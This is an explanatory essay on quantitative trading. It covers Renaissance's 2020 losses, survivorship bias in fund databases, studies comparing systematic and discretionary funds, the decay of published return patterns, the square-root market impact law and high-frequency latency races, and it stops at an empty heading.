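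The losses came largely from hedging, which here means offsetting the risk that the whole market falls. Renaissance told clients that its funds had hedged too little when shares collapsed in March. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that the models then "overcompensated" and hedged too much while shares recovered from April to June. For example, suppose the market falls by 30% and then climbs back to where it started. A fund with 80% of its money exposed to the fall and only 20% exposed to the recovery loses 24%, regains less than 9% of what is left, and ends up down by about 17%.

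The firm's explanation was that models trained on historical data would naturally behave abnormally in an abnormal year. Medallion, which is also a quantitative strategy, had one of its best years. Yet one Medallion investor told Institutional Investor, "There is nothing wrong with the models. It's just the world is wrong." The investor thought no quantitative strategy could have adapted to such price movements.

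A better explanation, from the same investor, is that RIEF holds its positions for six months to a year. A fund that holds positions for two days instead of nine months can make nearly a hundred times as many bets in a year. By the fundamental law of active management, it would have a Sharpe ratio almost ten times as high if its forecasts were equally good and its bets independent. A fast fund also gets feedback sooner. Within a few weeks of March 2020, it would have had results from thousands of trades made under the new conditions, before a slow fund had any.

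*Renaissance Says Losses Should Have Been Expected at Some Point* (2021) reports that Renaissance sent clients an analysis in January 2021 arguing that they should have expected losses of 20% to 30% at some point. The claim is easier to believe for some of the funds than for others. If a fund expects to make 8% a year with a volatility of 15%, and returns follow a bell curve, it will lose 19% or more about once in 28 years, and 32% or more only about once in 260 years. Real returns have more extreme years than a bell curve, so a 32% loss should be more common than that, but a client could still reasonably conclude that the risk was higher than the models had estimated.

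The outside funds have recovered since, though not smoothly. RIEF was up almost 12% after the first two months of 2025, then lost all of that gain. It rose 12.65% in November but was still up only 2.34% for the year, according to Taub (2025), in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. These figures imply that it was down about 9% at the end of October.

These funds all belong to one firm and share its research culture, so clever staff and fast computers alone can't explain Medallion's success. The comparison fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that a machine's advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. But RIEF also had far more money to invest, nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

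### How fund databases mislead

Medallion is one fund, chosen because it did so well. To judge quant funds as a group, researchers use commercial databases of self-reported returns, which have well-known faults.

The first is survivorship bias. Poorly performing funds close, and if a database then deletes them, the average of the rest is too high. Suppose a thousand funds have no skill, so their alpha averages zero, but luck spreads their results with a standard deviation of ten percentage points a year. If the worst tenth close and disappear from the data, the others appear to have an average alpha of about 2% a year.

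Backfilling has a similar effect. A manager may start five small funds in private, wait three years, and then report only the best one, adding its returns from those three years to the database. Since reporting is voluntary, a fund in trouble can stop reporting, so its last and worst months never reach the database. Some of the best results may be missing as well, because a fund like Medallion that doesn't want new clients has no reason to advertise.

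Press reports have the same problem. *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026) lists 33 hedge fund results for 2025. All are gains of at least 7%, and the list doesn't include RIEF.

### Systematic and discretionary funds compared

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful comparison of machines with people. It covers more than 9,000 hedge funds from mid-1996 to the end of 2014, including funds that had closed. It excludes backfilled returns and very small funds, and merges duplicates. It classifies a fund as systematic if a computer carried out its rules with little or no daily human intervention, and as discretionary otherwise.

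The researchers classed a fund as systematic if its description contained "algorithm", "approx", "computer", "model", "statistical" or "system". They left out "quantitative" because discretionary managers often use it too. This rough method picked out only 68% of the macro funds labelled systematic in the database, along with 18% of those labelled discretionary. The researchers examined a sample of the disputed funds and thought that most were only partly systematic. Still, putting any fund in the wrong group makes machines and people look more alike than they are.

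They then averaged the returns in each group, after fees and in excess of cash, and subtracted what an investor could have earned from risks that were well known by 1996. These included holding shares, government bonds and corporate debt, favouring small companies, cheap companies, recent winners or high-interest currencies, and owning options that pay out when share prices move sharply. The remainder is the alpha. Dividing it by the volatility that these risks don't explain gives the appraisal ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that might be skill. In the table, macro funds bet on things like interest rates, currencies and whole share indexes, and equity funds pick shares.

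| Type of fund | Return above cash | Alpha | Unexplained volatility | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic funds have a slightly better ratio in both the macro and equity comparisons, but the differences are well within the range of chance. The difference in alpha between the two kinds of fund has a t-statistic of 1.66 for macro and −0.11 for equity. Even the systematic macro funds' ratio of 0.44 gives a t-statistic of only about 1.9 over 18 and a half years. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two approaches performed about equally well.

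The alpha of 4.9% also depends on some debatable choices. Owning the options loses money in most years, much like paying for insurance. Systematic macro funds tended to behave as if they owned some, so the adjustment adds 3.2 points a year to offset that cost. The researchers also chose not to subtract the return from trend following in futures, a simple rule that many of these funds used, because few people had documented it by 1996. That choice makes sense for judging whether the funds were ahead of published research, but less sense for judging whether they had any skill beyond following a rule that is now easy to program.

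Within each market, the returns of systematic and discretionary funds were correlated at between 0.6 and 0.9, so people and machines mostly made and lost money at the same times. Which fund an investor chose mattered more than whether a person or a computer ran it. In every group, a fund at the 75th percentile earned at least 5.5 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th.

Three of the four researchers had ties at the time to Man Group, a large fund manager that sells systematic funds, and the fourth had worked for it. Rattray was its chief investment officer and Harvey advised it. They wrote partly to answer investors who avoid systematic funds. They therefore had a reason to favour these funds, so their finding that systematic funds performed about as well as discretionary ones is more credible than a finding of better performance would have been.

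All these returns are after fees. A fund that charges the traditional 2% of capital and 20% of profits must earn about 11.4% for its clients to receive 7.5%, so the programs may have earned much more than the table shows. After fees, though, clients' returns can still trail the stock market. *Hedge Fund Performance* describes a million-dollar bet the investor Warren Buffett made in 2007 that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. He won. A 2011 study by Dichev and Yu reached a similar conclusion about hedge funds as a whole.

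### Results in 2025 and 2026

Hedge funds have done better lately, with double-digit returns in 2025 for the second year running. The part of their returns due to alpha was the highest in more than thirty years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Hedge funds have momentum after posting double-digit returns last year*, which is the source for both figures. Goldman earns fees from these funds, so it isn't a neutral observer.

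Some large quantitative firms did very well that year. In Kumar's list, D.E. Shaw's two main funds returned 18.5% and 28.2%, and three AQR funds returned between 16.8% and 24.4%. AQR combines published academic strategies with machine learning. New money and profit increased its assets by $75 billion to $189 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *AQR's quant funds deliver strong returns amid volatility in 2025*. Winton, another quant firm, returned only 7.4%. The S&P 500 rose 16.4%, according to Business Insider's *2025 hedge-fund returns*, which also mentions a spell of unexplained losses at quant funds during the year. Many of these funds take less risk than an index fund, so trailing the index doesn't prove that they lacked alpha.

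Traders who relied on human judgement did at least as well at the top of the list. The best result, 45.1%, came from a fund that bets on events such as takeovers. Bridgewater's Pure Alpha II, a macro fund, returned 34%, its best year ever. But it had earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so the record year raises its average since 2012 to only about 5%.

Quant funds had a miserable year in 2026, as Davies described. But Hedgeweek reported that in October they typically lost only about 1%, while discretionary funds fell further. RIEF gained 6% that month. One month is far too short to show that either approach is better, but it suggests that machines and people don't always fail together, despite the high correlations Harvey and colleagues found.

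### What the machine contributes

A fund's return includes gains from many things its program didn't do, such as negotiating loans. If a fund borrows nine dollars for every dollar of its own and gets an interest rate half a point lower, its return rises by 4.5 points a year without any better forecast. Lower trading costs help even more. The forecast described earlier was worth 0.12% a week. A fund that pays 0.05% to open and close the position keeps 0.07%, while one that pays 0.10% keeps 0.02%, so the first earns three and a half times as much from the same forecast.

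Data and secrecy can help a fund without making its program any more intelligent, though their contribution is harder to measure. A firm that has collected and cleaned price records for decades can test ideas that a newcomer can't. Medallion's staff own much of the fund, which gives them a strong reason to stay and keep its secrets.

People also do the work that looks most like strategy. In its brochure, Renaissance describes its trading systems as the product of extensive research by staff with advanced degrees in mathematics and the sciences. When the hedging models failed in early 2020, the firm told clients that it was "vigorously exploring" ways to improve them and the systems that control them. The programs traded on their own from minute to minute, but people had to notice that conditions had changed, work out what had gone wrong and decide what to try next. An autonomous AI would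 have to do all of this itself, as well as the research needed to build the systems.

Bridgewater is trying something closer to that with a separate fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning and has raised more than $5 billion. The fund returned 11% in 2025, about a third of Pure Alpha II's return that year. If its true Sharpe ratio is 1, it will take about three more years to distinguish its results from luck.

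## What happens to strategies after they are published

Finance professors publish the trading patterns they find, along with the formulas and the years of data behind them, so anyone can check how hundreds of strategies performed afterwards. Outsiders can't do this for quant funds, which keep their patterns secret. On average, about half of a published strategy's original return disappears. This decline is called alpha decay, and economists disagree about its cause.

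When a strategy's returns fall after publication because competitors read the paper and copied it, the fall shows how quickly opponents in a market adapt. But if the pattern was partly a fluke, some of the return never existed, and that part of the fall shows only that the discoverer made a mistake.

### Measuring the fall

Most published patterns relate a share's returns to its rank on some characteristic. For example, companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have poor returns afterwards. To test this, a researcher sorts all shares by asset growth, buys the slowest-growing fifth and bets against the fastest-growing fifth. If the slow growers gain 1.2% in a month and the fast growers gain 0.6%, this long-short portfolio earns the difference, 0.6%.

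In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff retested 97 patterns that 80 studies had used to predict stock returns. They compared returns in the years the original studies covered (27 on average), in the gap of nearly five years between the end of those data and publication, and in the years since publication. Portfolios based on the patterns earned an average of about 7% a year in the original years, before trading costs. They earned 26% less in the gap and 58% less, or about 3% a year, after publication. The data ruled out both unchanged returns and a fall to zero.

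The gap between the end of the data and publication helps to separate luck from copying. Luck inflates a pattern's returns only in the data the researcher searched, so its effect should disappear when those data end. Most copying starts only once people can read the paper. Because some traders will have seen early drafts, McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline as the most that luck could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 points to publication.

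Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 patterns published by 2010, using US prices and company accounts. They dropped three that lost money even in the original years and nine more that had a Sharpe ratio below 0.3. After publication, the Sharpe ratio of the remaining 60 fell by 43% on average.

### Which patterns fall most

Falck and colleagues then tried to predict the size of the fall from what was known before publication. If copying is the cause, strategies that are easy to trade with a lot of money should fall further, so they measured how long each strategy holds its positions, how easily its shares trade and how large the companies are. If luck is the cause, the worst falls should come from strategies that look overfitted, or adjusted by the researcher to fit accidents in the data. Warning signs include a formula with many steps, or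 a good result that depends on a few extreme returns.

The year of publication was the best predictor and alone explained 30% of the variation. On the fitted line, a pattern published in 1990 kept all of its Sharpe ratio, one from 2000 kept half, and one from 2010 kept none. The signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Adding the measures of ease of arbitrage raised the total only from 45% to 47%.

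The year of publication fits both luck and copying, so this result supports luck less than it seems to. By 2010, researchers had found the obvious patterns and were searching harder with more complicated formulas, so they were more likely to pick up flukes. Hedge funds had also grown and could copy a new idea faster. If the year partly measures how much money was available for copying, it will absorb much of the effect of copying. Taken alone, the arbitrage measures explained 11% of the variation and the overfitting measures 15%, which isn't a big difference. Falck and colleagues conclude that both causes contribute.

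They also found that returns dropped sharply starting about a year and a half before publication, which they thought was possibly too fast for copying to be the cause. The drop was certainly faster than the years or decades Farmer expected. Luck doesn't explain the timing well either, because returns that were due to luck should fall when the original data end, which in McLean and Pontiff's sample was nearly five years before publication. Papers in that sample typically appeared online about a year before the journal version, so early readers are a plausible cause.

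### How much of the original return was luck

If a researcher backtests a thousand worthless rules, the best of them will typically have a t-statistic of about 3.2 by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Harvey, Liu and Zhu therefore argued in 2016 that a newly claimed pattern needs a t-statistic above 3, not 2.

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes more exact corrections. White's Reality Check estimates how good the best strategy tried would look if none of them had an edge. The deflated Sharpe ratio requires a higher Sharpe ratio the more strategies someone has tried, and allows for returns with unusual extremes. Both need a count of the failed attempts, which published papers rarely give.

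Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, get around this by looking at how widely published t-statistics are spread. They treat each one as a true value plus luck, where the luck has a standard deviation of 1. If the true values of researchers' ideas average zero with a standard deviation of σ, then

expected true value = (1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × observed t-statistic

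Luck accounts for all of a typical result if σ is 0, half if σ is 1, and a tenth if σ is 3. Of the 207 published patterns that researchers rebuilt, 74 had a t-statistic above 4, which would occur by chance alone in only about one of every 16,000 attempts. A σ of about 3 fits the data best. Several teams using more elaborate models estimate that luck accounts for 10% to 15%.

Returns were about 25% lower three years after the original data ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. Luck can't explain a fall that keeps growing for a decade, which supports a low estimate of luck's share. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 of the 50 percentage points to luck and the other 38 to a real change in the patterns' returns.

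### Signs of copying

Some of that change seems to come from traders acting on published research. McLean and Pontiff measured short interest, the fraction of a company's stock that traders have borrowed and sold. Before publication, it was slightly higher for the stocks that traders following a pattern would bet against than for those they would buy. After publication, this difference more than tripled, and trading volume in the affected stocks rose by nearly a fifth.

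Before publication, a pattern's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished patterns. Afterwards that link almost disappeared, and the pattern's returns moved with those of other published patterns instead, as we'd expect if the same funds had begun trading all of them. Patterns in shares that are expensive or risky to trade kept more of their returns, which also suggests that investors were copying published patterns.

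### Patterns that nobody had published

A good control would be a set of patterns that nobody could have read about. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann built one in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022). They combined 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios. Without using any theory, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the same years that a published study had used. After those years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51%.

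If publication caused most of the fall, the mined patterns should have held up much better, unless they contained more luck to begin with and this happened to offset the lack of copying. The strongest mined patterns from 1963 to 1980 can't have been mostly luck, because they lost nothing on average between 1981 and 2004. After 2004 they earned only about 40% of their original return.

The whole market seems to have changed in the early 2000s. Chen and colleagues found a general drop after 2004 that took away about 60% of the original return. Once they allowed for it, most published patterns returned almost the same before and after the end of the original study's data. Other researchers have linked the drop to the internet and cheaper trading, as well as to learning from journals.

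McLean and Pontiff tried to rule out a general trend by comparing patterns within the same month, and still found returns 53% lower after publication. But by the same method, returns were already 31% lower before publication, so publication itself accounts for a drop of about 22% of the original return. Traders probably competed much of the profit away, but many of them may have found the patterns without reading the papers.

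Chen and colleagues also built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, such as one that buys shares whose symbols start with A and bets against those whose symbols start with B. Some had large t-statistics, but as a group they earned roughly nothing afterwards. The search through company accounts was nearly ten times as large and did far better, so the number of patterns a machine tests matters less than whether the data contain anything to find.

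### The replication dispute

Some economists doubt that most of these patterns ever existed. Hou, Xue and Zhang tested 452 of them in a 2020 study. According to *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), 65% failed to reach the usual t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed a stricter test that adjusts for multiple testing.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen reached the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), which covers 153 patterns in 93 countries. The table shows how they get from Hou, Xue and Zhang's success rate of 35% to their own, with each row adding a change to the row above.

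| Change in method | Patterns that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more patterns, different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
| Leave out patterns the original papers never found significant | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with their own statistical model | 82.4% |

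Testing alpha instead of raw return produces the largest single jump. Shares that swing less than the market should earn less than other shares. If they earn the same, a portfolio that buys them and bets against the rest has a raw return of about zero. It therefore fails Hou, Xue and Zhang's test, even though investors in those shares got the same return for less risk. The statistical model in the last row starts with the assumption that every alpha is zero, then counts evidence from similar patterns in a pattern's favour. Adding the other countries left the rate at 82.4%.

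Kelly and Pedersen work at AQR, which sells strategies of this kind, so they have an interest in the result. But Chen and Zimmermann, who don't share that interest, also think the sceptics overstated their case. They calculate that only about 26% of Hou, Xue and Zhang's strategies were clearly significant in the original papers, so many of the "failures" had no clearly significant result to replicate. They also object that Harvey, Liu and Zhu called most findings in the field likely false. A pattern that misses a strict threshold may still be real, and those researchers' own estimates imply that only about 6% of published patterns are false.

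A high replication rate doesn't mean that the patterns still make money, because the test uses the average return over the whole history. A pattern that earned 0.6% a month for forty years and 0.1% a month for the next fifteen could easily pass. Jensen and colleagues find that returns fell somewhat more after the original studies than their model predicts, and say that either copying or data mining could be the reason.

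### Recent estimates and machine-made signals

For a large investor today, the remaining profit may be very small. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the median pattern earned about 0.48% a month across all shares up to 2005, but only 0.07% a month among large companies since then. This 85% fall reflects both the later period and the switch to large companies. Chen and Zimmermann found that giving large companies more weight cuts returns by about 35% even in the original years. After allowing for that, the fall over time is still very roughly three-quarters.

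Signals that machines find seem to decay too, but the evidence is thinner. *AlphaAgent* (2025) tested a public set of computed signals on Chinese shares, along with signals from an older automated search method. Over five years, their information coefficients fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to nearly zero. Signals from AlphaAgent's own system, which uses a language model to propose formulas, stayed at about 0.02. But the system's developers ran the test, so it wasn't neutral, and the language model may have learned in training which signals worked. *AlphaCrafter* (2026), which presents a rival system, gives the result a little support. It also found that AlphaAgent's approach limited decay between January 2024 and January 2026, while signals from another language-model system weakened.

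*Trading with the Devil* (2025) tracked a strategy based on TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model that anyone can download. The researchers retrained the model every week on the latest twelve months of data, but the strategy's Sharpe ratio still declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. They suggest that the market was absorbing the model's signals. But the release of each version did not visibly change the trend, and a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from two years of returns is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction, so a run of unfavourable markets could explain the decline just as well.

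*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) predicts that a signal's half-life will shrink from 5–7 years to less than 18 months as more firms trade with similar AI models. These figures come from a theoretical argument, not measured returns.

### What this says about secret strategies

Published patterns may be a poor guide to the ones that funds keep secret. Most published patterns use monthly prices or yearly accounts, while Medallion trades over short periods, and a researcher who found a lucrative pattern would have good reason not to publish it. Falck and colleagues point out that copying is a much smaller worry for a firm whose ideas become known slowly. Such a firm is as likely to overfit as an academic researcher, and it has no journal readers to catch the mistake.

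Rivals may easily find a trading strategy even if its owner keeps it secret. When Chen and colleagues ran their simple search on data ending in 1980, the strongest results included patterns in investment, share issues and inventories that journals published only decades later. Anyone with the same company accounts and enough computing time could have found them.

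## How trading on an edge uses it up

A trader can't make unlimited money from a pattern, even if no rival finds it, because the trader's own orders move the price against them. This effect, called market impact, limits the profit from even an excellent forecast. According to *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023), it is the main cost of trading for large investors.

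### What a large order does to the price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy or sell and the number of shares at each price. Suppose the book lists 1,000 shares for sale at $100.02, 2,000 at $100.03 and 3,000 at $100.05. A fund that wants 5,000 shares at once buys all the shares at the two lowest prices and 2,000 at $100.05. It pays $100.036 per share on average, and the lowest price left for the next buyer is $100.05.

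Most big orders can't be filled all at once. The offers available at any moment typically add up to only about 1% of a day's trading, according to *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018). A fund therefore splits its order and waits for new offers to arrive, which gives other traders time to notice. If they see steady buying, they may guess that more is coming or that the buyer knows something, so they raise their prices or buy first. Without this effect on prices, trading strategies would be "infinitely scalable" (Lemhadri, 2018, *Market impact in a latent order book*), meaning a fund could multiply its orders by a thousand and earn a thousand times as much.

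### The square-root law

A classic 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle predicts that impact grows in proportion to the size of an order. In practice it grows more slowly. Averaged over many orders, it follows the square-root law:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here, I is the impact, the percentage by which the price moves between the first piece of the order and the last. Q is the size of the whole order, V is the number of shares traded in a day, and σ is the stock's daily volatility. Y is a number close to 1 that researchers estimate from data. If σ is 2% and Y is 1, buying 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% moves it by 0.4%.

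The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which uses every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019, with labels that make it possible to follow individual traders. Many earlier tests relied on the private records of one bank or fund, and their estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, where 0.5 means a square root and 1 means direct proportion. Sato and Kanazawa treated a run of purchases or sales by one trader on one day as a single large order, then estimated the exponent for every heavily traded share in each of two periods, which gave them 2,299 estimates.

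The exponent averaged 0.489 across shares, with a standard deviation of 0.071, and Y averaged 0.84. To test whether the exponent really differed between shares, Sato and Kanazawa simulated the same orders in a market where it was exactly 0.5. Their method again gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The method therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and nearly all the variation between shares looks like measurement error. The exponents of 1,293 very active traders also clustered around 0.5, with about as much scatter as chance would produce, so there is no clear sign that any of them had found a way to avoid the law.

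Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the same exponent for Apple using only public data. These data don't show who is trading, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order, and counted any streak of at least a minute in which buyers or sellers clearly dominated as one order. This produced 1,012 orders and an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The interval is too wide to rule out much beyond impact growing in direct proportion to order size.

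The study covers one share over nine months, and the fit uses averages for only four groups of orders. A streak may also combine several traders' orders, so Vasaikar reports Y both as measured (0.69) and after a correction (0.34). I'd add that good news can cause both a streak of buying and a rise in the price, so some of the measured impact may come from the news rather than the buying.

*Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets* (Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu, 2025) gives broader support from US data. Across roughly 3,000 stocks between 2012 and 2021, a square root fitted price impact better than a straight line did, and the median exponent in ordinary daytime trading was 0.45.

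The square-root law fails for very small orders. In about eight million orders from US institutions, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues found that price impact grew with the square root of order size between roughly 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but almost in direct proportion to size below that. If $1 billion of a share trades each day, the boundary is about $1 million. A $100,000 order would then move the price by about 0.006%, rather than the 0.02% the law predicts, so small traders can mostly ignore their own impact.

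The law also describes only an average. The market reacts to the combined orders of many institutions as a whole. When *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) fitted the law to those combined orders, the law explained about 0.35% of the variation in daily price movements. A fund can't learn much about its impact from a single order, because the price would have moved anyway.

### Why a square root

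Researchers still disagree about why the relationship is a square root. One explanation is that most potential sellers don't place their orders until the price gets close to what they want. Suppose 1,000 shares are for sale one cent above the current price, 2,000 at two cents above, 3,000 at three cents, and so on. Buying everything up to ten cents above takes 55,000 shares, and buying everything up to twenty cents takes 210,000, so doubling the price movement takes almost four times as many shares. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data, but they had to assume that fast traders, who do most of the trading, put up no real resistance to a large order.

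Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) starts instead from the fact that price changes are hard to predict. If the market adapts to a trader's habits so that the impacts of successive trades add up like a series of coin tosses, the typical size of the total impact grows with the square root of the number of trades. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that this would require the market to pick out one trader's orders from an anonymous stream. Their employer, the hedge fund firm Capital Fund Management, has repeatedly looked for evidence that the market recognises its large orders and has found very little.

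### The most profitable order

Suppose a fund forecasts that a share will rise by α. Its profit is that rise minus the extra it pays because of its own buying. The extra is less than the final impact, since the first pieces of the order are cheaper. The square-root law holds throughout an order, as *Market Impact* (2022) reports, so the price has already made half its eventual move when the fund has bought a quarter of its shares. Averaged over the whole order, the extra cost is two-thirds of the final impact:

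profit = Q × (α − (2/3)Yσ√(Q/V))

A larger order earns the forecast rise on more shares but costs more per share. Profit is greatest when the last piece costs exactly as much as the fund expects to gain on it, which happens at

Q = V × (α/(Yσ))²

If the forecast is 0.2%, daily volatility is 2%, Y is 1 and daily volume is $1 billion, the most profitable order is $10 million. It moves the price by 0.2% and costs an extra 0.133% on average, which leaves an expected profit of 0.067%, or about $6,700, before other costs.

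| Size of order | Final impact | Average extra cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | 0.04% | $1,600 |
| $2.5 million | 0.10% | 0.07% | $3,300 |
| $10 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $6,700 |
| $20 million | 0.28% | 0.19% | $2,300 |
| $22.5 million | 0.30% | 0.20% | $0 |
| $40 million | 0.40% | 0.27% | −$26,700 |

Hey and colleagues also find two-thirds in a more detailed model, in which impact fades over time. Farmer's lone trader stopped when half the expected rise was gone, but in Farmer's model the trader pays the same final price for every share in an order.

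The $6,700 profit leaves out the cost of selling the shares. If selling has the same impact as buying, and the purchase's effect on the price has faded by then, the most profitable order falls to $2.5 million and the profit to about $1,700. But the example may overstate impact for big companies. Goyal and colleagues' estimates imply that an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price of a large company on the New York Stock Exchange by about 0.09%, not 0.2%. The most profitable order would then be about $48 million and the profit about $32,000, before the cost of selling.

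Better forecasts raise profit far more than proportionally. If α doubles to 0.4%, the best order size quadruples to $40 million. The fund also earns twice as much on each dollar, so its profit rises eightfold, to about $53,000. A small lead in accuracy could therefore produce a big lead in profit, and a fund that earns eight times as much as a rival may have forecasts that are only twice as good.

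But a share's trading volume limits how much any opportunity in it can earn. Suppose a program could predict with certainty that this share was about to rise by 2%, ten times the original forecast. If it bought 10% of the day's volume, about the most for which the law has good support, it would make roughly $1.6 million. Even a perfect prediction of the share's next move is worth no more than that here, because buying much more would push the price up to the predicted level.

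### How funds respond

A fund can respond by trading more shares in more markets. If it found a hundred opportunities like the original one every trading day, it would make about $170 million a year before other costs, but it would have to buy $1 billion of shares a day.

Expanding into other markets adds less capacity than one might expect. Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can use before market impact removes its profit. *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012), a preliminary paper, estimates the capacity of four well-known strategies using nearly $1 trillion of real trades by one large investment manager. Each strategy in the table buys the shares described and bets against shares with the opposite characteristics.

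| Shares the strategy buys | Capacity in the US | Capacity in 19 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | $103 billion | $156 billion |
| Cheap companies | $83 billion | $190 billion |
| Recent winners | $52 billion | $89 billion |
| Very recent losers | $9 billion | $13 billion |

Adding 18 countries raised capacity by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.3. The last strategy has the least capacity because it must replace its shares so often. The researchers' estimates of trading costs were less than a tenth of earlier ones, which came from data on the average trader. All three researchers had ties to AQR, so they had an interest in finding low costs. They later extended the work in *Trading Costs* (2018), which covers $1.7 trillion of trades.

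These capacities are break-even points. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) instead defines capacity as the investment at which profit peaks. Under the square-root law, profit peaks at four-ninths of the break-even point, which is about $4 billion for the last strategy in the US.

Machine learning can make the problem worse if models are trained only to forecast accurately. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, used such forecasts to build a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of about 2 before trading costs. The portfolio lost money after costs for an investor with $10 billion, because it relied heavily on short-lived signals in small companies. A model they trained to maximise returns after costs made money, but larger investors still got worse results than smaller ones.

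Funds also slow their orders down, but it is unclear how much this helps. *Beyond the square root* (2014), a study of several million US orders, found that impact depends on the pace of trading as well as the size of the order. Bouchaud and colleagues say that pace hardly matters, and that an order that makes up 0.1% of trading while it runs has essentially the same impact as one of the same size that makes up 1%.

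Waiting between orders should help more, because impact fades once the buying stops. If a fund splits an order in two and waits for the impact of the first half to disappear, its impact cost falls by about 29%. But the forecast may lose value in the meantime. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (Rasekhschaffe, 2026) tested trading signals that a language model had written from options data. In one version, trading a day later cut the Sharpe ratio from 2.62 to 1.46.

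Traders can also save money by choosing when to trade. Goyal and colleagues found that, for large companies on the New York Stock Exchange, an order moves the price about half as much in the closing auction, which sets the day's final price, as it does in daytime trading. Halving the price impact makes both the most profitable order size and its profit four times as large. However, these auctions handle only about a tenth of daily volume.

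A fund can also cap its size. It makes sense to err on the small side, because trading too much costs more than trading too little. In the first table, an order a quarter of the ideal size earns half the maximum profit, while one four times the ideal size loses four times that maximum. Hey and colleagues likewise find that a fund that underestimates the cost of large orders can lose money even when its forecast is accurate.

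A fund's percentage return starts to fall long before its profit in dollars peaks. In the example, the fund keeps 0.16% of a $1 million order but only 0.07% of a $10 million one. A falling return at a growing fund therefore doesn't show that its programs have become worse at forecasting. A manager who charges a fee on assets has a reason to let the fund grow past the peak. Renaissance's staff own much of Medallion and have no such reason, which may help explain why the firm limits the fund's size.

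## Speed races between trading machines

A fund that splits up a large order may take hours to trade on a forecast. Other opportunities vanish in less than a thousandth of a second, and only the first program to reach the exchange profits. High-frequency traders race each other for these opportunities, which economists call latency arbitrage (latency is the delay before a message arrives). No person can compete at this speed, but winning a race takes very little strategy. Firms may also spend much of what they win on becoming faster.

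### One race, step by step

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.02 on the second. A big buyer then pushes up the price on the first exchange until the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer there is $100.06. The offer on the second exchange is now stale, and anyone who buys all 1,000 shares at $100.02 gets shares worth about $100.06 each, a profit of about $40.

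The market maker's program detects the change and sends a message to cancel the offer. At almost the same moment, rival programs send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker loses nothing. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gets the shares, and everyone else gets a message that they were too late.

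Being as fast as its rivals gives a market maker little protection. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, the economist Budish (2023) explains that if N firms, including the market maker, have identical equipment, each is equally likely to arrive first, so a rival "snipes" the stale offer with probability (N − 1)/N. With five firms, that probability is 80%.

All five firms saw the same public price change, and under the semi-strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, nobody should profit from public information. Budish argues that exchanges violate the hypothesis by design, because they process messages one at a time, so someone is always first. He says prices are "extremely easy to predict in the extremely short run", although economists often say that short-run price movements are nearly impossible to predict.

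Races also occur across different assets whose prices move together, such as S&P 500 futures and funds that hold the same shares. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that these correlations hold at human timescales but break down completely at high-frequency ones. For a few milliseconds after the futures price jumps, a program that has detected the jump can roughly predict where the fund's price will go.

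### Counting the losers

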